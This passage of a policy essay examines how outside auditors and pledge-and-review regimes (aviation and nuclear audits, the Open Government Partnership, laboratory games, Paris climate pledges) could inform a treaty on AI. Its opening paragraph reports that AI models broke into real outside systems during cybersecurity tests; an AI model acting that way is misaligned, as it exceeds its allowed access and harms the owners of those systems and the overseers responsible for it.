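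A voluntary auditor can be useful before it has reached any conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The following month, staff preparing transcripts for METR came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

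### How three bodies audit governments

Some outside auditors have a firmer right to audit governments than METR has to audit Anthropic. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) examines how governments regulate airlines, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material, and the Open Government Partnership (OGP) reviews governments' plans to become more open.

| | ICAO | IAEA | OGP |
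|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor judges | Safety regulation, against common standards | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use | Whether a government carried out its own plan |
| Access | The regulator's files and staff, with visits to companies | Declared sites, and more under an optional protocol | Public documents and interviews |
| What the public sees | Scores and serious safety concerns | A yearly statement with few details | Full reports |
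| What can follow | Other states restrict the country's airlines | Referral to the UN Security Council | Loss of active membership |

ICAO, a UN agency, audits governments but does not certify airlines. Its auditors work through several hundred standard questions, such as whether the government has enough trained inspectors and whether it checks an airline properly before licensing it. The answers produce a percentage score, and the world average is a little under 70%.

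These audits began in the 1990s as voluntary and confidential. The United States had already started its own assessments of foreign regulators, and ICAO's members made the UN audits compulsory from 1999. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that ICAO should publish the results. A government could still withhold consent, but ICAO would name any that had not consented by March 2008. Norland could accept a similar rule that let it block its review panel's reports but not hide that it had done so.

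ICAO cannot ground a plane, but its findings can lead other states to restrict a country's airlines. In early 2015 its auditors found that Thailand's regulator had licensed airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and ICAO publicly flagged the country in June. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. The United States did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

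Other governments had both a reason and a legal right to act. Their own citizens fly on Thai planes, and the 1944 Chicago Convention requires a state to recognise another's airline and pilot certificates only if they meet minimum international standards, so an audit that finds poor regulation can release other countries from that duty. It is hard to say how many accidents the audits have prevented, because aircraft and training have improved over the same period.

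Two features limit the comparison with a hybrid treaty. ICAO judges governments against common standards, which its members have been developing since the 1940s, rather than promises they wrote themselves. The Chicago Convention also excludes military, customs and police aircraft. Norland's neighbours could learn from an audit on this model whether Norland supervises its AI company properly, but the audit would not cover the defence laboratory.

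### Iraq and the nuclear inspectors

Under the nuclear safeguards required by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure the material, check the records, and leave seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

Iraq was a party to the treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors far greater access. They discovered that Iraq had spent years secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspections had tested whether Iraq's declaration was accurate but did little to check whether it was complete. The IAEA had a legal right to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it had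 no practice of using that right to look for undeclared plants.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They can also swab surfaces for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

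The IAEA's yearly conclusions depend on how much access it has had. For a state with only the older kind of agreement, it concludes at most that the declared material remained in peaceful use. For a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material did, which means it has found no sign of a secret programme. In recent years only about 70 to 75 states have received this broader conclusion. An AI review panel could make the same distinction. It could honestly report that Norland's declared models passed their tests, as long as readers understood that the finding didn't cover undeclared models.

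Physical evidence has also exposed a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea said that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Analysis of samples suggested that it had done so at least three times. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The audit had detected the false declaration, but the governments that received the result could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the programme, and North Korea eventually built nuclear weapons.

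An auditor can also lose access because of a damaging report. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, in an operation it had been preparing for much longer, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept weaker inspections than its other members. They choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and the American version of the Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude activities of direct national security significance. The treaty was designed to stop other countries from acquiring weapons, so these exemptions didn't defeat its purpose. A treaty on dangerous AI that exempted the United States and China in this way would not cover most of the leading developers.

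### Grading governments on plans they wrote

The Open Government Partnership is the closest existing match to a hybrid treaty, although it is not a treaty. Eight governments founded it in 2011, and about 75 countries have since taken part. Every few years, each government works with civil-society groups to write an action plan, which may include promises to publish its contracts or reveal who owns companies. Researchers from the partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then grade each commitment on its potential effect, whether the government completed it, and its results.

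In roughly the first decade, governments fully or substantially completed about two-thirds of their commitments, but the commitments scored poorly on ambition, with reviewers rating fewer than one in five as potentially transformative. *OGP Vital Signs* (2021), the partnership's own review of ten years of data, found that about one in five commitments produced significant early results.

Governments will often keep written promises even when the only penalty for breaking them is a bad report. But they choose what to promise, and some promise things they were already doing. A completion rate of two-thirds is less impressive if many of the promises were easy. *Vital Signs* found that governments that gave the public more say in their plans tended to make more ambitious commitments and achieve more, but those governments may already have been more committed to openness.

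Britain's plan for 2021 to 2023 included a promise to develop the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government could keep that promise even though departments were slow to use the standard. A reviewer of Norland's pledge would likewise need to grade both whether Norland had done what it pledged and what had changed.

The partnership can punish a government only by lowering its status, and a government that no longer wants approval for its openness loses little by leaving. The partnership made Azerbaijan inactive in May 2016 over restrictions on civil society, and did the same to Turkey that September for failing to produce a plan. Hungary left that December, after the partnership upheld complaints about its treatment of independent groups.

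The American plan of December 2013 was one of the few to cover national security. In it, the government promised to release more information about foreign intelligence surveillance, including yearly figures on how often it used certain legal powers. It published the first figures the following June. The government made this promise six months after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked details of the agency's surveillance programmes. This is an encouraging example of a commitment that a government set for itself about secret work, but the agencies decided what to declassify, and the outside reviewer could not inspect the rest.

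### Certifying a country's regulation of AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed applying the aviation model to AI. They called the new body the International AI Organization. It would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models, and would work roughly as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a government should regulate civilian AI.
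2. Its auditors check whether each government has adopted suitable rules and enforces them.
3. It certifies the governments that pass.
4. Member states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions advanced chips.

The fourth step gives certification its force, as access to foreign airports does in aviation. The Financial Action Task Force's lists put similar pressure on countries through banks. If Norland's government stopped enforcing its AI law, Norland's exporters would lose customers and complain to it. The auditors would also need less access to trade secrets, because they would mostly examine the regulator and could leave the company to it.

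Under the proposal, the organisation writes the minimum standards, so it is not a hybrid treaty. A weaker version could certify only whether a state had turned its own pledge into domestic law and was enforcing it. Norland would still choose its own pledge, and a neighbour could trust that Norland's AI company was bound by it. But Norland could obtain a certificate for enforcing a very lenient law.

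The full proposal faces several objections. Customs officers can see whether a plane comes from Thailand, but they can't see which AI model helped to design a washing machine. An import ban would invite disputes under trade law. It would also put much less pressure on the United States or China than on Norland, since few countries could afford to stop buying from either. Finally, the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a risky project into its defence ministry and keep its certificate. Trager and his co-authors limited it this way partly because states would be more likely to accept it.

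*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, raises a broader objection. It warns that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed. It notes that states now often prefer to extend existing bodies, and that the United States has moved towards non-binding agreements.

No government has set up the organisation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither audits anyone. The idea has become more practical in one respect, because the framework laws give an auditor material to examine that barely existed in 2023. The United States would be an awkward case because its framework laws are state laws, while the federal government signs treaties.

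*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Trager and others, concluded that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technical breakthroughs, although some would need years of preparation. Such research makes future audits more feasible, but it doesn't give states a reason to accept them.

### What an auditor can do without an enforcer

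An auditor can do much of an enforcer's investigative work. It can decide what a vague promise requires in a particular case, as METR did when it applied Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It can also report that secret evidence is worse than the public evidence without disclosing the secret evidence. Norland's review panel could do both if Norland let it see the laboratory's records.

An auditor can also help other states punish a breach. Governments that suspect Norland of skipping a test risk retaliating against an innocent country, and a trusted finding reduces that risk. The Thai case shows this can work quickly when the other governments have something to withhold and their own reasons for withholding it. They would have such reasons if Norland's company wanted to sell an untested model abroad. If the model stayed inside the defence laboratory, they would have nothing comparable to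 withhold, except perhaps chips.

An auditor can enter a building only if the owner consents or someone else has the power to compel access. Inspectors learned the truth about Iraq after it had lost a war, and North Korea refused them. METR has employee-like access because Anthropic granted it. A treaty could improve on this by making access a binding duty and having the panel publish every refusal, which would at least prevent Norland from refusing in secret.

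An auditor also cannot do much about a pledge that covers only Norland's company, since the panel could truthfully report that Norland had kept every promise. Reviewers could separately grade how much the pledge covers, as the Open Government Partnership grades ambition, but governments still make mostly modest promises after years of such grades.

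## Laboratory experiments and models of pledge and review

Governments in the Open Government Partnership make mostly modest promises even though reviewers grade them, but nobody can observe what the same governments would have promised without grades. Researchers can make this comparison in a laboratory by randomly assigning people to groups with and without a review, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the review. The players are usually students, which is partly an advantage because their behavior can't depend on features specific to companies or states, such as shareholders or an army.

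### A climate game with grades

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, ran the experiment that most resembles a hybrid treaty. They put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student had a fund of €19 (slightly less in the first few groups), five black poker chips worth €0.10 each, and 15 red poker chips worth €1 each.

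A student could keep a chip or give it to the group, and every member received €0.05 for each chip given. The group also faced a catastrophe that would cost each member €20 and was certain to happen if the group gave 50 chips or fewer. Above 50, each extra chip cut the risk by two percentage points, reaching zero at 100. The black chips stood for cheap ways of cutting emissions and the red ones for expensive ways, although the instructions did not mention the climate. A group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving red ones.

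Suppose a group has given 60 chips and one student considers adding a red one, worth €1. She would get €0.05 back, and her expected loss from the catastrophe would fall by 2% of €20, or €0.40, leaving her €0.55 worse off. But each of the five members, including her, would gain the same €0.45, for a total of €2.25. If everyone gives everything, each student ends up with €24, compared with €14.50 if nobody gives anything. A student who keeps her red chips while the other four give everything can expect €32.25.

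The game had three steps:

1. Each student proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target.
2. Each student pledged a number of chips.
3. The students gave chips in two rounds, and saw after the first what everyone had given.

Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. Some groups had no review. In the others, students graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) and saw each member's average grade. Depending on the group, they graded after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or after the second round. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

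Review raised students' ambitions more than their contributions. The average proposal for the group target was about 79 chips without a review, and about 92 when students knew they would grade one another, either after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose, though the evidence for this is weaker. In every version, students on average pledged less than the target and gave less than they had pledged.

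None of the three reviews produced a statistically significant increase in contributions. The largest increase, 19%, came from grading at the end (P = .112). If review had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. The increase would matter if it were real, because it cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. Each version had only nine or ten groups, and contributions varied greatly between them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

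Students were graded after the last round, so the grade could only have affected what they did because they expected it. Barrett and Dannenberg found that students who expected a review proposed higher targets, that higher targets went with higher pledges, and that higher pledges made students expect more from each other. Students who pledged more and expected more from others then gave more, but review had no effect on giving apart from these pledges and expectations.

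The timing of the review also changed what students rewarded. When they had seen only pledges, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. When they graded between the two rounds of giving, pledges no longer affected the grades. When they graded at the end, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade than one who had given the same amount but pledged less. A panel that reviewed Norland's pledge before Norland had acted might similarly reward an impressive promise, which Norland could easily make.

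A few selfish players could undermine a whole group's cooperation. Eleven groups gave at least 75 chips, and only one of them contained a student who had given five or fewer in the first round. The six groups that gave 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 such students. Other players noticed the low contributions and cut their own in the second round. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that it would be imprudent to rely on review alone to change such players' behaviour. This is a serious problem for AI, where one or two uncooperative states could account for much of the danger.

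### How large a penalty would have to be

In this game, a student who has pledged a red chip saves €0.55 by keeping the chip, provided the group is above 50 chips. If she cares only about money, an enforcer can get her to honor her pledge only by making her expect to lose more than €0.55 for breaking it.

If an enforcer detects a broken pledge with probability p and then imposes a fine F, the expected penalty is pF, which must exceed €0.55. Everyone in Magdeburg could see every contribution, so a fine of €0.56 would have been enough. If the enforcer caught only one broken pledge in ten, the fine would have to exceed €5.50. Secrecy at Norland's defence laboratory would therefore make any given fine less effective, even if somebody had the power to impose it.

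If a group is certain to stay below 50 chips, contributing a red chip does not change the risk, so the student gets back only €0.05 and would save €0.95 by keeping it. A fine that is large enough when most players cooperate may therefore be too small when few do.

A bad grade can work like a fine if people dislike it enough. The students who still broke their pledges evidently preferred the money. Even a large fine for breaking a pledge would give students no reason to make one, because a student who pledged nothing could keep every chip without breaking her word.

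### Fining players who break their own pledges

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested such fines on 371 participants at the National University of Singapore. Groups of three played 18 rounds online. In each round, a player chose to produce between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 currency units for each one. Production also raised the risk of a disaster, which wiped out a player's earnings for that round. The risk was the square of the group's total production divided by 100, so a total of 60 units created a 36% risk for each player.

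Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60% risk of disaster. The group would do best if each produced 19.2, with a 33% risk.

After three ordinary rounds, some groups began making pledges, each lasting three rounds. Each player pledged a maximum level of production, the group voted on the whole set of pledges, and each player then decided whether to join. In some of these groups, members who exceeded their pledges paid a fine of 8 currency units per extra unit. Separately, some groups had peer evaluation, in which players awarded one another reputation points. The player with the most points had a tree planted in their name in Indonesia.

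| Version | Average production | Players who joined | Pledges below the player's earlier production | Pledges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 23.5 | | | |
| Evaluation only | 23.2 | | | |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and evaluation | 23.5 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
| Pledges, fines and evaluation | 23.6 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

Fines made players more likely to keep their pledges, but neither fines nor evaluation reduced production. The average pledge in each version allowed between 25.4 and 26.3 units, more than players produced and about what selfish players would have produced with no agreement. Del Ponte and colleagues had set the fine high enough for players to reach the best outcome if everyone joined with ambitious pledges, but players could avoid the fine by promising little or staying out.

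Peer evaluation may even have made pledges less ambitious, although that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Players gave fewer points to those who produced more, but losing points did not make anyone produce less afterwards.

These results are a reason for caution in judging a treaty by how often states keep their pledges. They also suggest a limit to the framework laws. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to promise less. A company in California cannot opt out of the law, so if it doesn't expect to keep a promise, it can avoid a fine only by writing an easier one. Norland could write an easier pledge or refuse to sign the treaty.

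Fines can work when they are harder to avoid. Del Ponte and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Todd Cherry and David McEvoy in which players paid deposits and lost them if they broke the agreement. Contributions rose when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. A treaty could ask states for deposits too, but it would still need a minimum standard for pledges. Otherwise, a state could recover its deposit by keeping a trivial promise.

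### When weak pledges are worth having

Weak pledges may still be worth having if they lead more states to join. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models a negotiation in which each state proposes its own contribution and all must accept the full set. If any state refuses, they wait and start again. "Review" in this model is therefore a chance to veto the pledges before they take effect, whereas a hybrid treaty's panel would mostly check what states did afterwards.

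The veto achieves nothing if states know how patient the others are. Suppose everyone expects Norland to offer 10 units, and it offers 9.9. The others accept, because they would lose more by waiting than the missing 0.1. The same reasoning applies if everyone expects 9.9, and to each lower offer, until Norland offers only what it would have contributed without a treaty. If Norland is unsure how patient the others are, they might refuse a low offer, so it offers more to reduce that risk.

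A simple version of the model has n identical states. Each gains α from every unit that another state contributes, and contributing x units costs it βx²/2. If a state gives each other state's payoff a weight of w, compared with 1 for its own, it pledges

x = w(n − 1)α/β.

Harstad assumes that w is 1 in a traditional negotiation, where states trade concessions. Under pledge and review, w is at most one half under fairly ordinary assumptions about the uncertainty, and close to zero if there is little uncertainty. With the same members, pledge and review therefore produces pledges at most half as large as those from a traditional negotiation.

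Harstad also models the decision to join. In a 2020 version of *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, a state is willing to join only if the number of members, n, is no greater than 1 + 2/w, where w is the weight. Traditional bargaining (w = 1) therefore attracts three members, while a weight of one tenth attracts 21. At these sizes, each member's pledge is 2α/β in both cases, because the larger membership exactly offsets the lower weight. The 21 states together therefore contribute seven times as much as the three. The exact offset depends on the assumed cost function, but more generally, an undemanding treaty can achieve more in total by attracting more members.

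This advantage disappears if there are few states to attract. If only three states matter, all three would join either kind of treaty, and traditional bargaining would give the larger pledges. Harstad finds that members prefer pledge and review when there are many potential members but few who would join regardless. These conditions fit climate change better than frontier AI, since most leading AI developers are in the United States and China. The model therefore gives some reason to negotiate common obligations for AI instead of letting each state write its own. That reason would weaken if many more countries became able to train dangerous models, or if the two governments could not agree on any common obligations.

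Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a simplified version of the bargaining model on 310 participants at the University of Auckland. They played in pairs, and each player had 12 units per round. Every unit contributed paid each player 0.75, so the contributor lost 0.25 while the pair gained 0.5.

In the versions with review, a pair's pledges took effect only if both players accepted them. Otherwise, each player received a fallback payment, which was 12 for everyone in one version and randomly either 6 or 18 in the other two. Players learned the random amounts before pledging in one of those two and after pledging in the other. The theory predicted pledges of 12 when players pledged without knowing the amounts, and of no more than 2 when the fallback was fixed.

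The players did almost the opposite, pledging an average of 6.2 units in the uncertain version and 7.6 in the fixed one. Average contributions were 2.6 without review, 3.5 and 3.3 with review and random fallbacks, and 5.5 with review and a fixed fallback. All three forms of review raised players' earnings by about 10%. Contributions held up over 20 rounds with the fixed fallback but fell steeply without review.

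Lippert and Tremewan suggest that many people are willing to cooperate if their partner does, and that a veto lets them offer a lot without risking exploitation. But players in their Auckland experiment could not break a pledge once both had accepted it, because the computer carried it out. The experiment is therefore better evidence for enforced conditional promises than for publishing pledges and reviewing them later. Norland could offer to delay a dangerous model if its rivals accepted similar delays, but the states would still need a way to make sure everyone waited.

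### Foreign criticism and voters

Students in these games answer only to themselves, whereas a government may care about its voters. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz asked Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Each of the 2,884 participants in the main experiment then read that the government had cut emissions by 25%, by 5% or not at all. Half also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

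| What the government did | Approval without criticism | Approval with criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Criticism therefore mattered mainly when the government had done something but not enough. Without criticism, keeping the whole promise instead of a small part raised a government's approval by only nine points. The gain was about 30 points if other countries criticised only broken promises. This is the best experimental evidence that publicity could partly replace an enforcer.

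A government can limit the damage, however, by apologizing and promising to do better. In a follow-up experiment, this reduced the 22-point loss to eight points, while telling other countries not to meddle reduced it only to 16 points.

The participants also had a clear percentage and a plain account of what the government had done. Voters in Norland would have to hear that the national AI institute had skipped a test, understand why it mattered and believe the foreigners who complained. A vague pledge would make all of this harder. Tingley and Tomz leave open whether such criticism could influence an autocratic government like China's.

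An earlier study, *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020), found that a pledge can change opinion even before anyone breaks it. Americans chose between cutting emissions by 25%, at a cost of $32 a month per household, and cutting them by 10% for $10. Without a pledge, 36% preferred the larger cut. That share rose to 65% if the government had pledged a 25% cut, but fell to 28% if it had pledged only 10%. If a modest pledge on AI also made a modest policy look good enough, a pledge that covered only Norland's companies could make voters less inclined to ask about the defence laboratory.

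UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* reports on a survey of climate policy experts, in which 77% supported using naming and shaming and 57% expected it to affect their own country's performance substantially. These experts know their governments far better than students do, but they may also overestimate the importance of a process they have spent much of their careers on.

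### Students as stand-ins for companies and states

The experiments are useful because they separate the effects of the rules from the effects of the kind of actor. In Singapore, players facing fines for breaking their own pledges promised very little, although they had neither a company's legal department nor a state's military secrets. OpenAI and Norland have the same incentive to promise little, so such experiments are relevant to both.

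Officials might still behave differently from students. Brad LeVeck and colleagues compared the two in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (2014), using a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The 102 experienced policy and business figures were more likely than students to refuse low offers. Diplomats might therefore veto low pledges more readily than the players in Auckland did, which could either improve the pledges or end the talks.

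The small groups are less of a problem for AI than for climate change, since only a few states have leading developers. But the students in Magdeburg played the scored game only once, with people they had not played with before, while states deal with one another for decades and can remember a broken promise. The experiment may therefore understate the value of a good reputation.

Secrecy probably has the opposite effect. In all the laboratory games, players saw exactly what the others had done, at no cost. In Magdeburg, players who expected more from others gave more themselves. Such expectations are harder to sustain if a rival can hide its conduct.

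The games also gave players equal power and, in Magdeburg, equal losses from a catastrophe. If one player there would lose only €5 instead of €20, giving a red chip would return €0.15 to that player instead of €0.45, and the penalty needed to make them keep a pledge would rise from €0.55 to €0.85. Similarly, it would take a larger penalty to make a state keep its pledge if it believed it could protect itself from dangerous AI, and other states would find it harder to impose that penalty if the state were also powerful.

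## The record of national climate pledges

Students in a laboratory live with their pledges for an hour or so. Governments have been making pledges under the Paris Agreement for more than a decade, and no other treaty has tested binding procedures around self-written commitments on so many states. The procedures work roughly like this:

1. Every five years, each party files a new climate plan (NDC), which should go further than its last one.
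2. Every two years, each party files a transparency report on its emissions and its progress towards its target. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion.
3. Technical experts review the report and make recommendations. Other governments can then question the party about its progress.
4. A committee of 12 members follows up missing documents.

The Paris Agreement's implementation and compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", according to the UN climate secretariat's summary, *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (UNFCCC, 2026). The Agreement also doesn't oblige a party to reach its own target, although the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion found that parties must make a serious effort.

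A government can file its climate plan on time and still promise little, or promise a lot and do nothing. Timely filing, the size of the promise, and its implementation therefore need separate evidence.

### Filing the documents

The latest national climate plans were due on 10 February 2025. Only 13 of the 195 parties filed by then, among them Brazil, Britain and the United States. Most of the others took between seven months and two years to file.

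| Date | New plans filed |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (the deadline) | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The September figure comes from IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs*, and the November 2025 figure from Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). Forty-nine plans arrived in the six weeks before that year's climate conference, so governments seem to have treated the conference as the real deadline. By the newest count, 86% of the remaining 194 parties have filed. That figure comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments failed to adopt at the following conference, in Antalya.

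It is fairer to compare large AI developers and governments on how quickly they updated their documents than on whether they had any, because both groups had older ones in place. All six developers had a safety framework online when SB 53 took effect. The compliance committee found in July 2026 that every party had a climate plan in force, because the previous round had not yet expired, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). The slowest of the six companies published new text within five months of the law taking effect, while 27 governments had still not filed a new plan 21 months after their deadline. But governments had the harder job, because a climate plan affects every ministry and industry in a country.

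States were more punctual with the transparency reports, which mostly describe what has already happened. The first reports were due at the end of 2024. C2ES, an American climate policy group, counts 208 procedural failures that the committee took up in 2025, of which 171 concerned missing plans. If most of the other 37 concerned transparency reports, then about 70% of the 119 parties obliged to report had done so on time or soon afterwards. By July 2026, 105 of the 119 had submitted everything required of them. Of the 75 poor or small island states that could choose whether to report, only 28 had done so. That difference might show that a binding duty works, but these states also have the fewest officials to write reports.

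Reviewing the reports takes even longer. Experts had completed 112 reviews by November 2026, six weeks before the second round of reports was due. The committee has warned that the reviews need enough funding.

### What the committee did

In April 2025 the committee found that most parties had missed the deadline for new plans and decided to send them letters, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. It closes a case when the plan arrives, and writes back if the government replies with an excuse or a promised date. By July 2026 several of those dates had also passed. The committee can offer a consultation, which it holds by video because it has no money to meet in person.

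Twelve parties had answered none of the letters. At two meetings in 2026, the climate committee's members disagreed about whether to name them publicly. In July the members postponed the decision again and invited the twelve to a consultation in September. They also agreed to discuss naming them in the annual report, depending on how the twelve responded. The committee had still not named them 17 months after the deadline for new plans. The UN's aviation agency, by contrast, arranged to name governments that blocked publication of its audits.

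The committee has even less power over what the documents contain. It may consider a transparency report with "significant and persistent inconsistencies" only if the party concerned consents, and in July it was still working out what that phrase means. The Paris Agreement has no equivalent of California's Attorney General, who can investigate OpenAI without its consent.

It is unclear whether the letters had any effect. The number of missing plans fell from 171 to 45 in about 15 months, but many governments were already writing theirs, and the conference in November 2025 gave them a more public reason to finish. The committee may have had more influence on small governments that had forgotten to submit a form. Between March and July 2026, 16 parties replied to the committee about their plans.

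The United States was one of the few parties that filed on time. The Biden administration submitted its plan in December 2024, and President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal a month later. Withdrawal requires only one year's notice, so the United States left in January 2026. It had also been outside the Agreement for a few months in 2020 and 2021, and it faced no penalty under the Agreement either time. In July the committee complained that the secretariat's public registry still labelled some plans "active" even though they came from countries that were no longer parties, or not yet parties.

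e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reports a UN estimate that the American withdrawal and the accompanying policies will add about 0.1°C to global temperatures. AP's *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) attributes the UN's worse projection for this century largely to the United States abandoning its climate efforts. Still, no other party has left, and more than 140 have filed new plans since Trump ordered the withdrawal.

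### What the plans promise

The Agreement lets governments choose what kind of target to set. In Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, a breakdown of 154 plans from the first round shows how far the choices differed:

| Kind of target | Plans |
|---|---|
| A cut measured against a forecast of "business as usual" | 78 |
| A list of policies and actions, with no overall target | 35 |
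| A limit on total emissions | 32 |
| A limit on emissions relative to something else, such as economic output | 9 |

Only a pledge to limit total emissions has a clear effect on warming. The most popular kind of pledge depends on a forecast that the government usually makes itself. If a country expects its emissions to double by 2035 and promises to keep them 30% below that forecast, it has promised an increase of 40%. If its economy then grows slowly, it could keep the promise without doing anything.

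Plans have since become somewhat clearer. Parties must now supply the information needed to understand their plans, and the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that 89% of the new plans it examined had targets covering the whole economy, up from 81% of the same parties' earlier plans. But parties have never agreed on which features every plan must have. They tried again at Antalya and failed, as reported in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network.

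A government might make a vague pledge because it wants to announce an impressive target without being held to it, or because it is unsure what it can deliver and wants to promise little in case it fails. Tørstad and Wiborg compared the vagueness of all the plans with their ambition, which they measured by how much warming each plan implied. The vaguer plans were less ambitious on average, and the pattern was stronger among democracies, where voters and courts can punish a government for breaking a promise. In a related survey experiment in five democracies, people's support for a climate agreement depended more on whether countries were likely to comply than on how much they promised.

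Tørstad and Wiborg conclude that uncertainty makes governments cautious. The comparison between countries cannot establish this by itself, because a government with few statisticians may also have little money for cutting emissions. Its plan would then be vague because it lacks statisticians and modest because it lacks money. But the result counts against the idea that vague plans are mostly empty boasts.

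Uncertainty probably also helps explain why AI companies' frameworks are vague. If Norland's AI pledge were as vague as many climate plans, its neighbours should also expect it to commit Norland to little.

The plans are too modest to meet the goals the same governments agreed in Paris. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the shortfall every year. In its October 2026 report, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP concludes that a breach of the 1.5°C limit is now unavoidable. To return below 1.5°C by 2100, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but emissions would fall by only 11% to 15% if every government kept its pledges in full.

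The UN climate secretariat uses an earlier baseline year and gets a smaller figure. It estimates that 154 new plans would put emissions 6% below their 2019 level by 2035, or 9% below if poorer countries also met the targets they have made conditional on outside help, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*.

Researchers can calculate this shortfall because climate policy has a common unit and a common goal. Nobody can yet add up companies' safety frameworks or states' AI pledges and say how much danger would remain.

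### Whether governments keep their promises

Most current targets are for 2030 or 2035, so it is not yet certain which countries will meet them. The transparency reports include a section on progress. The secretariat published its first synthesis of these reports in 2025, but IISD describes it as only an initial picture.

The gap between promises and policies is the best early sign of whether governments will keep their pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. UNEP's figure for current policies is 2.8°C, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Taken together, governments are therefore close to doing what they promised, mainly because they promised so little beyond what they are already doing. Some countries'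 targets are weaker than their current policies, and Climate Action Tracker has a special rule for leaving these targets out of its projection.

The pledges may still have had an effect, since governments may have adopted some of their current policies because of them. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), who runs the UN climate secretariat and has every reason to credit the Agreement, argues that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without UN cooperation. Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year over the previous quarter-century. But solar and wind power also spread faster than even optimists had forecast, and nobody has cleanly separated the treaty's effect from that of cheap solar panels.

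For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg surveyed more than 800 diplomats and climate scientists about how ambitious countries' pledges were and how likely countries were to keep them. They found that the countries with the boldest pledges also had the most credible ones, and that Europe's were exceptionally credible. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in credibility than any other factor. The costs and benefits of cutting emissions made no statistically significant difference.

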